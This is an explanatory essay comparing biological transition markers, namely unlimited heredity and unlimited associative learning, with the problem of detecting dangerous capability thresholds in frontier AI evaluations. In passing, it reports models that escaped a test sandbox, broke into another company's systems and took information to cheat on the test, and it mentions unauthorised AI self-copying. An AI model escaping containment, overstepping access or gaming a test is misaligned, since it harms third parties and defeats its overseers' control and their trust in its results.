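# Transition markers as a way to detect dangerous AI capability thresholds

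## Capability thresholds and the tests meant to detect them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Many promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of ability. That point is hard to identify because a test score is only indirect evidence of what the system could do in the world. Biologists who study the origins of life and of consciousness have a similar difficulty, and some look for a transition marker, which is a single observable property whose presence is evidence that a major transition is complete. It is an open question whether the same kind of inference could show that an AI system has crossed a dangerous threshold.

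A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of its time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take this definition from the British government and note that the frontier moves as models improve. Their examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, would no longer qualify today.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a frontier model has an ability that could contribute to severe harm. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, a model's danger depends on how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harm. An impressive skill alone does not make a model dangerous. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment perfectly does not provide the centrifuges needed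 to do it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, describes several kinds of evaluation that developers use. The least demanding compares a new model with an older one on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model the developer already considers safe, testing can usually stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts believe keeps an attacker from succeeding when it is missing, such as laboratory skill that novices lack. In a threat simulation, the most demanding method, people work through a harmless imitation of an attack with and without the model, and evaluators compare their success rates.

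### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. It comes with an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), because anyone who obtains them may be able to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

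A conditional commitment can win support from people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon can support it because it will bring safeguards soon, and those who expect them in fifty years, or never, can support it because it requires little more than testing until such models appear.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some policies also cover autonomous replication, in which a model obtains resources, copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Open-ended learning, the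 ability to keep acquiring new skills or knowledge without a preset limit, is not on METR's list of capabilities that companies track, although it is the ability closest to the marker that biologists have proposed for consciousness.

### Capability and risk

Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, but people often confuse them with risk thresholds, as OpenAI did when its 2023 framework called its capability levels "risk thresholds". Koessler and colleagues distinguished the two, defining a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as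 broadly acceptable below one in a million.

An equivalent limit for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This is more principled than a capability threshold because harm is what people ultimately care about. But nobody can yet reliably estimate such probabilities, which depend on the model's abilities, how many people want to misuse it, how competent those people are, and how well society has prepared.

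Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect approach, in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its day-to-day decisions mainly on it. They also discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk. Because compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, they would use it only as a first filter.

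Judging risk from a test score requires two inferences, first from the score to the capability and then from the capability to the likely harm. A transition marker could help only with the first. Even a perfect marker of expert-level skill in virology, for example, would not show how many people would use that skill to hurt anyone.

### What a pass or a fail can show

Developers rarely test the exact capability that worries them. The most direct experiment, which nobody can run, would ask people without relevant expertise to produce and release a weapon, and compare those who had the model with those who didn't. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that developers usually test a strictly easier task instead. For example, a model that answers biology questions worse than a person without AI help is unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons production.

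Evaluators choose a rule-out test so that failing it is evidence that the model is below a capability threshold, and a rule-in test so that passing it is evidence that the model is above the threshold. A test that works for one purpose may not work for the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluation results, gives an invented example with multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of that skill, because choosing an answer from a list is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

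An easy test provides much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose 98% of models above a threshold pass the test, and 60% of models below it also pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is above the threshold by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, while a fail multiplies them by 0.02/0.40, or 1/20. A pass is strong evidence only if models below the threshold almost never pass, so passing an easy test cannot be strong evidence.

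The 98% figure depends on good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's abilities. Suppose that, because of poor elicitation, only 70% of models above the threshold passed, while the share of models below it that failed stayed at 40%. A fail would then multiply the odds that a model is above the threshold by 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which is too small a change to rule out much.

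Serious evaluators therefore work hard at elicitation. They may test a version of the model that is less likely to refuse requests, or train it further on the skill in question. They may also give it a scaffold, which is software that lets the model act as an agent by connecting it to tools and feeding it the results of each step. With a scaffold and internet access, a model can succeed at tasks it fails when it can only answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, because scaffolds keep improving, a model may fail a bottleneck assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with later tools. The result of a rule-out test can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

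Better models bring a different problem, saturation, in which models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. In the example above, if 95% of models below the threshold came to pass, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.03. Something like this has happened in biology. When Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced the third version of its safety policy, it reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. These tests were good at ruling out danger while models failed them, but the company can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low. It does not think that they make a strong case that the risk is high either, and it calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

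### The appeal of a single sign

A good rule-in test is therefore missing. A single clear sign would be convenient because it would take less effort to check than the alternatives. Anthropic, for example, supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence on biological risk, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

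Developers could also decide in advance what sign would show that a model has crossed a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to set their score thresholds before running a test, to guard against bias. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that a company has strong incentives to decide afterwards that its own model's risk is acceptable. That is harder to do if the company has already stated its criteria publicly.

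A clear enough sign would also be hard to dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test, as CSIS recounts. Their score would mean very little, but the break-in is strong evidence of offensive skill, and disputes about the design of the test questions would not weaken it.

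Relying on one sign leaves less room for judgement. Microsoft says in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow for judgement while the understanding of these risks is still developing. A more serious problem is that the sign may appear too late. The Carnegie Endowment primer advises developers to leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. A sign that appears only once the capability is fully present leaves no buffer, and in the Hugging Face case the evidence appeared at the same time as the harm.

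### From biology to AI

The biological method is at least meant to provide the right kind of test. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, describe a transition marker as a property that requires a set of abilities that are together sufficient for the new state, such as being alive. Finding the marker is evidence that the transition is complete. They also say that their proposed marker can show that an animal is conscious but not that it isn't, which makes it only a rule-in test in the vocabulary of AI evaluation.

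The corresponding question for AI is whether there is an observable property that a model can show only if it has abilities sufficient for a dangerous capability. Any model that showed such a property would be over the threshold. The comparison is an analogy and may not hold, since frontier developers do not generally use the term "transition marker" and their evaluations grew out of risk management and security testing.

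Of the few authors who have connected evolutionary transitions with AI, the best known are Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Szathmáry helped create the theory of major transitions in evolution. In their 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they examine the conditions under which AI systems could begin to undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish settings where humans control which systems reproduce from those where selection arises from the open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought they had overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, and that the stakes justify acting before the evidence is conclusive.

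That dispute is partly about what would count as having crossed the line, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the line measurable. Theirs is the nearest published proposal to a transition marker for AI. They would have assessors check a deployed system for five properties:

- the ability to replicate or create new instances of itself;
- heritable persistence, so that prompts, memories, tools or code carry over from one version to the next;
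- mechanisms that produce variation, such as self-modification or further training;
- selection pressures, for example from benchmarks or market performance;
- access to an environment, through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The assessment covers the whole system in which a model runs, because a model that cannot evolve alone might do so once other software stores its changes and starts new copies. Rana and Singh list the five abilities that make up the new state, which is the first step of the biological method, but they do not take the second step of finding a further, single property that requires all five.

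## What a transition marker is and what it allows one to infer

The method comes from research on the origin of life, a field that has no agreed definition of life. But researchers largely agree on a list of capacities, called the hallmarks of life, that would together be enough for life. A transition marker for life must depend on every one of them.

### Gánti's chemoton

The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti was one of several researchers who built formal models of minimal life in the 1960s and 1970s, as *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* recounts. He started from a list of capacities, which the 2025 paper *Consciousness* gives as boundary maintenance, metabolism, dynamic stability, information storage, regulation of the internal environment, growth, reproduction and death. According to *The Triadic Principle of Biology*, however, Gánti's definition of life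 rests on five absolute criteria. The exact count isn't very important, because the method needs a list long enough to be convincing, and a redundant item doesn't make the list less convincing.

Gánti then designed a simple chemical system that would have all of these capacities. He called it the chemoton, and it has three parts:

- a metabolic cycle, which takes in food molecules and makes more of its own components, as well as the building blocks of the other two parts;
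- a template, which is a chain molecule that copies itself from those building blocks;
- a membrane, which encloses the other two and keeps their molecules concentrated enough to react.

The reactions of the three parts consume and produce molecules in fixed proportions, so the parts grow in step. When the membrane's surface has doubled, the chemoton splits in two, and each half inherits some of the templates.

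Zachar, Fedor and Szathmáry (2011), in *Two Different Template Replicators Coexisting in the Same Protocell*, simulated a chemoton with two kinds of template, one of which added new units up to 100 times faster than the other. The faster copier would normally dilute the slower one to extinction, but both survived inside the chemoton because the reactions that supplied their building blocks were reversible and the system kept dividing. This is only a simulation, but it illustrates how much the parts of such a system depend on each other. A single property can be evidence for a list of capacities only if those capacities are connected in a similar way.

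### Limited and unlimited heredity

Gánti chose unlimited heredity as his marker. Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith later developed the idea, beginning with the difference between multiplying and inheriting. Maynard Smith's example of something that multiplies without heredity was fire. It spreads by making more fire, but its colour and temperature depend on its surroundings, not on whether a match or a burner lit it.

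Some things have only limited heredity. A prion, for example, is a misfolded protein that passes on its shape by making other proteins misfold in the same way, but few such shapes exist. In *The evolution of replicators* (2000), Szathmáry calls heredity limited when the number of possible types is smaller than or about equal to the number of individuals in a realistic population, and unlimited when the possible types far outnumber the individuals.

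A chain of *k* units, each of which can be any of *n* kinds, has *n<sup>k</sup>* possible sequences. DNA has four kinds of unit, so a strand of 100 units has 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>, variants. One such strand weighs around 5.5 × 10<sup>-20</sup> grams, so a single copy of every variant would weigh about 40 million times as much as the Sun. By contrast, a population of a thousand individuals with only a dozen possible heritable states could contain each state about 80 times over. Once every state had appeared, mutation could only produce states that had existed before, so selection would have no new variants to act on.

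Most of the variety comes from the order of the units. Szathmáry also considers hypothetical droplets that would pass on the number of molecules of each kind but not their arrangement. For 100 molecules of four kinds, his formula gives at most 176,851 variants, and the true number would be lower because many mixtures would be unstable.

Where limited heredity ends is less clear. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, draw the line where the number of possible states equals the population size. In a population of one million, a four-letter chain of ten units (1,048,576 variants) would then have unlimited heredity, while a chain of nine units (262,144 variants) would have limited heredity. Taken literally, the rule would even give unlimited heredity to the system with a dozen states in a population of ten. Birch and colleagues use a more demanding standard, which requires that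 real lineages have no serious prospect of exploring all the possible forms, even over the age of the universe.

Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo, in *On plants and principles*, object that the environment actively shapes which possibilities organisms realise, and that this undermines the claim that heredity is unlimited. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *The learning-consciousness connection*, accept the point about the environment but deny that it matters here, because "unlimited" describes the number of possible variants, which is vast whichever few of them ever exist. This reply seems right, since the marker depends on that number and not on which variants evolve.

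### From life to other transitions

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka turned Gánti's work into a general method. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2015), in *The teleological transitions in evolution*, suggested that it could also be used to study the origins of minimal consciousness and of rationality. In the form that they later gave it with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, the method has three steps:

1. List hallmarks that are jointly sufficient for the state in question.
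2. Find one property that requires all of them.
3. Use that property to date the transition, and build models of the simplest systems that could have it and of how they might have evolved.

The third step is the practical reason for having a marker. Researchers who disagree about what life is can still agree to look for the earliest evidence of unlimited heredity, or to try to model the simplest system that could produce it. Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed unlimited associative learning, an open-ended form of learning within an animal's lifetime, as a marker for consciousness.

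Gánti had a model of how his hallmarks fit together, and the 2015 version of the method also develops a model after listing the hallmarks and before choosing the marker. The three steps above leave the model until after the marker is chosen. Halina, Harrison and Klein argue in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* that this is a mistake, because without a commitment to some underlying mechanism, the method cannot distinguish "clusters" of sufficient properties from mere "clutters". In their 2021 reply to other critics, Birch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not explained how their hallmarks of consciousness were related, and they added a model that does so. They pointed out that Gánti's hallmarks can also look miscellaneous until one sees his model, the chemoton.

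### Viruses and computer viruses

Viruses seem to be a counterexample. Their genomes are long enough for unlimited heredity, but they have no metabolism of their own, and many biologists do not consider them alive. Computer viruses seem to be an even bigger problem for the method, because they copy long strings of digits that can vary without practical limit, yet they have no chemistry at all.

Birch and colleagues answer that viruses and computer viruses both depend on living things. A virus can reproduce only inside a living host, so a world could not contain only viruses. A long RNA molecule copying itself in an unstructured chemical soup would not last. Computer viruses exist because people write them, so they could not have come before life. Birch and colleagues therefore distinguish original implementations of a property from derived ones, which can exist only in a world that has at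 some point contained the original.

The same reply would apply to human ideas, which Szathmáry discusses for other reasons. He argues that ideas have unlimited heredity because language can express an indefinitely large number of them. Ideas are not alive, but they spread only because living people learn and repeat them.

The reply preserves the claim that unlimited heredity is impossible without life, but it also means that an observer can conclude less from seeing the marker.

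### The inference, premise by premise

In its simplest form the argument is:

1. Any system that has all the hallmarks is in the state.
2. Any system that shows the marker has all the hallmarks.
3. This system shows the marker.

Therefore, this system is in the state.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is false as stated, because viruses show the marker but lack several hallmarks. There are two ways to repair the premise.

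One response is to weaken the premise to say only that if the marker exists anywhere, systems with all the hallmarks exist or have existed somewhere. Birch and colleagues defend this weaker claim against the counterexamples. The marker then no longer shows that the system being observed has all the hallmarks itself. Astronauts who found a computer virus on a memory stick on a dead planet could conclude that there had been life somewhere, but not that the memory stick was alive.

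The other option is to restrict the second premise to original implementations and to add to the third premise that this system's version of the marker is original. *Consciousness* does something similar by applying the claim to "any autonomous system" with open-ended heredity. The argument then supports a conclusion about the system itself again, but the observer has to know where the marker came from or what it depends on, which the system's behaviour may not reveal. This is rarely a problem for wild animals, because nobody designed them, but it is a much greater problem for AI systems, which people build and train.

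The first premise depends on agreement among researchers about the list. Birch and colleagues note that a longer and more demanding list makes it more plausible that the items suffice. They claim only that the items suffice given the actual laws of nature and, in the case of consciousness, in living organisms. A longer list also makes the second premise harder to establish, because the marker must require each additional item.

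For unlimited heredity, chemistry supports the second premise. When a short strand of nucleic acid copies itself without help, the copy has to separate from the original before either can be copied again. Long strands stay stuck together for too long, but cells can copy them because cells have enzymes that unwind them. Copying also requires the right building blocks, which the inside of a cell supplies. A mixture of ordinary building blocks and their mirror images stops RNA from replicating. There is also a circular problem, known as Eigen's paradox, because a large genome needs enzymes to survive copying errors, but enzymes cannot exist without a large enough genome.

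Together these facts make it plausible, but don't prove, that long, variable sequences need a metabolism to make their materials and a boundary to hold everything together. DNA-based heredity is the only known biochemical example of unlimited heredity, so the premise generalises from one case, and chemists might one day find a system that works with less.

Doubts about the separate premises add up. If someone is 90% sure of each of the three, the argument guarantees only 70% confidence in the conclusion, or about 73% if the doubts are independent. The conclusion might be more likely than that for other reasons.

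### Why the absence of a marker proves little

Even if everything with the marker is alive, some things without it may be alive too. In the basic version of Gánti's own model, the chemoton, the template consists of a single kind of unit, so it can pass on only the length of its chains. This is limited heredity, yet the chemoton was designed to meet the criteria for life. *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* (Irvine, 2021) describes a possible path from non-living systems to "minimal" living systems with limited heredity, and then to "full" living systems with unlimited heredity. A test for the marker, unlimited heredity, would miss the minimal living systems.

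Not everyone would count the middle stage as life. *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1997) says that life depends on replicators that can exist in an indefinitely large number of forms. If so, unlimited heredity is necessary for life as well as sufficient, and its absence would show that a system is not alive. But this inference requires a further claim about what life is, which the method is meant to avoid.

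Birch and colleagues expect grey areas in any major transition that does not happen in a single jump. Their examples are a simple chemoton without a replicating polymer, and a replicating polymer on the surface of a rock without a membrane. Whether either is alive depends on one's theory of life. They compare the transition to a dimmer switch. A bacterium is still clearly alive and a sugar molecule clearly isn't, but a positive marker cannot settle the cases in between.

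For the same reason, a marker gives only the latest possible date for a transition. If the oldest evidence of unlimited heredity were 3.5 billion years old, life would have arisen no later than that. It could have arisen much earlier if the first living things had only limited heredity or if older evidence has not survived.

Some markers give a more useful date than others. Birch and colleagues point out that sophisticated language could technically serve as a marker of consciousness, but it would show only that consciousness arose no later than behaviourally modern humans, which hardly anyone doubts. A better marker appears as early as possible while still requiring all the hallmarks. These two aims conflict, because a less demanding property appears in more systems but is also more likely to turn out not to require all the hallmarks.

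### Markers, definitions, correlates and checklists

Several other kinds of evidence resemble transition markers but support different conclusions. The table shows what an observer could infer from each if it worked perfectly.

| Kind of evidence | Relation to the state | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Necessary and sufficient | In the state | Not in the state |
| Transition marker (original form) | Sufficient, because it requires all the hallmarks | In the state | Undecided |
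| Correlate | Tends to occur with the state in the cases studied | More likely in the state | Less likely in the state |
| Checklist of indicators | Each item is partial evidence | More likely with each item | Less likely with each missing item |
| Rule-out test | Passing is necessary | Undecided | Not in the state |

The difference between a marker and a correlate matters most in unfamiliar cases. Living things on Earth tend to give off carbon dioxide, for example, but so do fires and volcanoes, and the correlation alone is no reason to expect the gas to indicate life on another planet. A marker comes with an argument that the property could not exist without the hallmarks. A good argument should also hold for systems nobody has studied, but without one the supposed marker is only a correlate.

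An observer using a checklist must look for each item separately and decide how many are enough. A marker replaces the list with one observation. Irvine doubts that unlimited associative learning works this way. She argues that it partly redescribes the hallmarks of consciousness as kinds of learning, so testing for the marker amounts to testing for some of the hallmarks one at a time. Unlimited heredity partly faces the same objection, since reproduction and information storage are already on the list of hallmarks of life. The objection is weaker for metabolism and a boundary, which are not part of the idea of heredity and which chemistry gives independent reasons to expect alongside it.

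### The contrast with rule-out tests

Transition markers are informative when a system passes them, unlike rule-out tests, which check for a necessary condition and so are informative when a system fails them. If every living thing must have a boundary, for example, then something without a boundary is not alive. Having a boundary proves very little, because soap bubbles have boundaries too.

Researchers have not always distinguished necessary markers from sufficient ones. In 2016, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka wrote in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* that one could study a major evolutionary change by finding a trait "necessary for the transition". A trait that was only necessary could be used only to rule the transition out. In another 2016 paper, *The evolutionary origins of consciousness*, they described Gánti's marker as "sufficient"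 for attributing lasting existence to a minimal living system. Only the second description fits the 2020 definition and allows one to infer the state from the marker.

The critic Jon Mallatt urged Birch and colleagues to add a negative marker to their positive one. He proposed that an animal without integrated internal maps of its body and the outside world is not a serious candidate for consciousness. They found the idea attractive but declined, because they did not want to infer the absence of consciousness from the absence of any one component. Their reason was partly strategic, since researchers agree much more about what is sufficient for consciousness than about what is necessary, and each claim about necessity would lose some of the people whose agreement the method depends on.

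A field with both kinds of test could sort systems into three groups: those that fail the rule-out test, those that show the marker, and those that do neither, which would remain undecided. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology is an example of the third group.

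## Unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness

Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed unlimited associative learning (UAL) as a marker of consciousness. UAL is the most developed transition marker apart from unlimited heredity. Consciousness here means having experiences of any kind, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain, and doesn't require language, planning or thinking about oneself.

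Associative learning links one event to another, or an action to its result. Learning that a buzzer comes before food is classical conditioning, and learning that pressing a lever brings food is instrumental, or operant, conditioning. Many simple animals can learn in at least one of these ways. Unlimited associative learning (UAL) is the learning counterpart of unlimited heredity because the associations an animal could form far outnumber those it will form in its lifetime.

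### Five features

Birch and colleagues define UAL by five features:

- Compound stimuli: the animal can learn about a combination of features as a unit. Honey bees can do this with visual patterns.
- Novel stimuli: the cue can be something that has no inborn or learned meaning for the animal. Pigeons and goldfish can learn to tell apart compound stimuli that are new to them.
- Second-order conditioning: once an animal has learned that one cue predicts food, it can learn that another cue predicts the first. Honey bees can do this with odours.
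- Trace conditioning: the cue ends before the outcome begins, so the animal has to bridge a gap. Fruit flies can bridge gaps of up to 20 seconds, according to experiments that Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, describes.
- Quick revaluation: the animal soon changes its response when a good thing turns bad, or the reverse. Honey bees can learn a new rule when experimenters swap which cue brings a reward.

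The list of features has grown since Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, in which UAL had only the first three, as *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019) reports.

Birch and colleagues argue that the five features form a natural cluster, meaning that they tend to occur together because they rely on overlapping mechanisms. An animal in the wild often perceives only part of a pattern and has to fill in the rest. If the whole pattern already has a good or bad value, learning that something else predicts the part is a form of second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns, the animal must keep one in mind while it examines the other, and trace conditioning also requires it to remember something that is no longer present. These abilities would be of little use if the animal could not revise the values it has learned, because a predator can suddenly appear at a feeding place.

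### Eight hallmarks

The argument that UAL is a marker depends on eight capacities that are meant to be jointly sufficient for consciousness. The table gives the reason UAL might require each of them, at least in a basic form.

| Hallmark | Meaning | Proposed role in UAL |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Information from the senses, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to those systems | Combining several senses |
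| Binding and differentiation | Perceiving a blue box, not just blueness and boxness | Forming compound stimuli |
| Selective attention and exclusion | Making some stimuli stand out | Picking a stimulus out from the background |
| Intentionality | Representing the world and one's own body | Storing links between stimuli |
| Integration over time | Connecting information from different moments | Learning chains of associations |
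| Evaluative system | Treating things as good or bad | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Agency and embodiment | Selecting actions and having a body to carry them out | Linking actions to their results |
| Self/other distinction | Telling the effects of one's own movements from outside events | Learning what one's actions caused |

In 2021, Birch and colleagues added a model to connect these capacities. In it, a central unit exchanges signals with units for sensation, movement, memory and evaluation. The design closely resembles global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Jablonka and Ginsburg report in *Living and Experiencing* that work on fish points to a closer connection between consciousness and memory for events, which may require some changes to the model.

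### Which animals have it

After reviewing published experiments, Ginsburg and Jablonka conjectured that UAL occurs in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies) and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). This would suggest that consciousness arose separately in the three groups, and that it arose in vertebrates no later than the Cambrian period, which began more than 500 million years ago. They tentatively conjectured that sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms lack UAL.

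As far as Birch and colleagues knew in 2020, however, nobody had tested all the features of UAL together in any species. Researchers had found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but always in separate experiments. In honey bees, the evidence for learning about compound stimuli came from experiments with visual stimuli, and the evidence for second-order conditioning came from experiments with smells. These two abilities might depend on different mechanisms, neither of which amounts to UAL.

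Birch had made this criticism before he co-wrote the 2020 paper. He noted that people can do some of the kinds of learning in the package without awareness, so it is crucial to show that an animal has the whole package. Evidence about the parts is good evidence for the whole only if the parts form a natural cluster. But to check that, researchers would need to know which species have which features, and they don't.

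Claims that an animal cannot learn something are also risky. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a review of the evolution of intelligence, concluded that cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones, do not appear to learn by association. The one positive report, about a sea anemone, had failed to replicate. Then in September 2023, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*, a team led by Jan Bielecki and Anders Garm reported that Caribbean box jellyfish, which have no central brain, can learn to see and avoid obstacles. The team traced the learning to the rhopalia, small structures that hang from the animal's bell, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*. Five training sessions were enough, but only if the researchers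 paired two stimuli.

The jellyfish result doesn't refute the marker, because nobody has shown that box jellyfish have the other features of UAL. Jablonka and Ginsburg still think that cnidarians are unlikely to be conscious. But the result does show that an animal may be capable of a kind of learning that experiments have failed to find.

### What could refute the marker

If the five features form a natural cluster, they should develop together as an animal grows up, with each feature helping it acquire others. They should also tend to occur in the same species. Damage that impairs one feature should impair the others to some extent. For example, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also partly impair the other features. Birch and colleagues do not require perfect correlations, so these predictions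 are hard to refute with a single exception.

The prediction about consciousness is riskier. If a person does not consciously perceive a stimulus, they should be unable to learn about it in the ways that make up UAL, although simpler learning may still be possible. Experimenters can test this with masking, in which a second image follows so quickly that people do not notice the first. They can also test people with blindsight, who respond to objects in part of their visual field without any experience of seeing them. The tests have to use humans because only humans can report what they experienced.

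Birch and colleagues predict that experience of a stimulus and the ability to perform UAL on it should "come and go together", which is a stronger claim than a marker needs. If people could experience a stimulus without being able to perform UAL on it, the prediction would fail, but UAL could still be a reliable sign of consciousness. Its reliability would be in doubt if people could perform UAL on stimuli they did not experience.

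### Evidence from human learning

The best-known evidence comes from Clark and Squire, who played people a tone and, after a short gap, blew a puff of air at them. According to *Fishnition*, people learned to respond to the tone only if they noticed that it predicted the puff. Awareness seems unnecessary in delay conditioning, where the cue is still present when the outcome begins. In *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, none of the 11 people who did a memory task during training reported how the tone and puff were related in time, but they still learned to blink at the tone.

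Trace conditioning, however, may not be a reliable marker of consciousness when it occurs alone. Gottlieb cites an experiment in which sleeping people learned by trace conditioning, and *Fishnition* mentions successes with masked cues and with patients in a vegetative state.

There is similar evidence for other features. Lipp and colleagues found that people could learn to associate a picture, such as one of a wallaby, with an electric shock even when they saw it only subliminally. Birch says this comes close to a counterexample because some of the pictures were new and compound, but the learning did not involve second-order conditioning. For revaluation, Birch and colleagues cite evidence that people need conscious experience to relearn quickly which cues matter. But *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes cats without a midbrain or forebrain that slowly learned which of two tones predicted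 a shock, then learned the reverse when the experimenters switched the tones.

Some of the disagreement may come from two meanings of awareness, since a person can be aware of a stimulus without being aware of what it predicts. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, gave 81 people pairings of a spoken word and a vibration on one hand. For some combinations of word type and hand, a loud noise began 0.8 seconds after the vibration ended. Brain activity showed signs of learning in the 50 people who worked out the rule, but not in the other 31.

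This experiment combined compound stimuli with a gap in time, so it is closer to UAL than most. But because everyone could easily hear and feel the stimuli, the result suggests only that people must notice a relationship to learn it. It does not show whether they could learn about stimuli they never experienced. Pavlov and colleagues also could not rule out learning that would appear in slower bodily responses, such as sweating. *One Link to Link Them All*, a study of associations people form indirectly through a chain of stimuli, also found that awareness had a strong influence, but it was awareness of the relationships.

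In 2021 Birch and colleagues reported seeing no evidence of anyone performing the whole UAL package unconsciously. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a counterexample can't turn up until someone runs the right experiment. In 2019 Birch did not know of any experiment that had even looked for second-order conditioning with subliminal stimuli and failed to find it.

UAL may also be a stricter marker than necessary. Jablonka and Ginsburg discuss a 2023 study by Skora and Scott suggesting that all instrumental learning in humans requires consciousness. One explanation is that human consciousness is so dominant that it takes part even in learning that doesn't need it. Another is that simple instrumental learning already indicates consciousness. In that case, box jellyfish would also be candidates, since *Associative learning (2023)*, a commentary, describes their obstacle avoidance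 as a form of operant conditioning. But Birch cites two studies that found operant conditioning with subliminal stimuli, so the simpler marker may fail even in humans.

### One marker or two

Irvine's objection that UAL partly redescribes its own hallmarks applies to about half of the list. Learning about compound stimuli directly tests binding, and trace conditioning directly tests integration over time. Reward learning tests for an evaluative system, and learning across several senses tests for global broadcast. The objection is awkward for Ginsburg and Jablonka because they criticised other approaches for merely redescribing the conditions for consciousness.

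Irvine thinks UAL is a poor test for the other hallmarks, which are intentionality, agency, embodiment and the self/other distinction. Together, these amount to an animal's ability to represent itself acting in space and choose actions that serve its goals. An animal could use that ability to steer around a moving obstacle without learning anything new. Irvine therefore suggests a second marker based on how animals represent and control their own movement.

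Birch and colleagues reply that emphasising three-dimensional space gives too much weight to vision. An animal with no such representation might still experience smells and touches, and researchers can look for UAL in animals without good distance vision. They add that UAL requires an animal to distinguish the stimuli it causes from those it doesn't. Their reply is a good reason not to demand spatial representation of every conscious animal, but it does not show that a learning test can detect goal-directed control of action. Irvine's case for a second marker therefore remains fairly strong. Irvine does not think needing two markers would do much harm, since tests of learning would still be useful for studying many of the hallmarks.

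### Transition to what?

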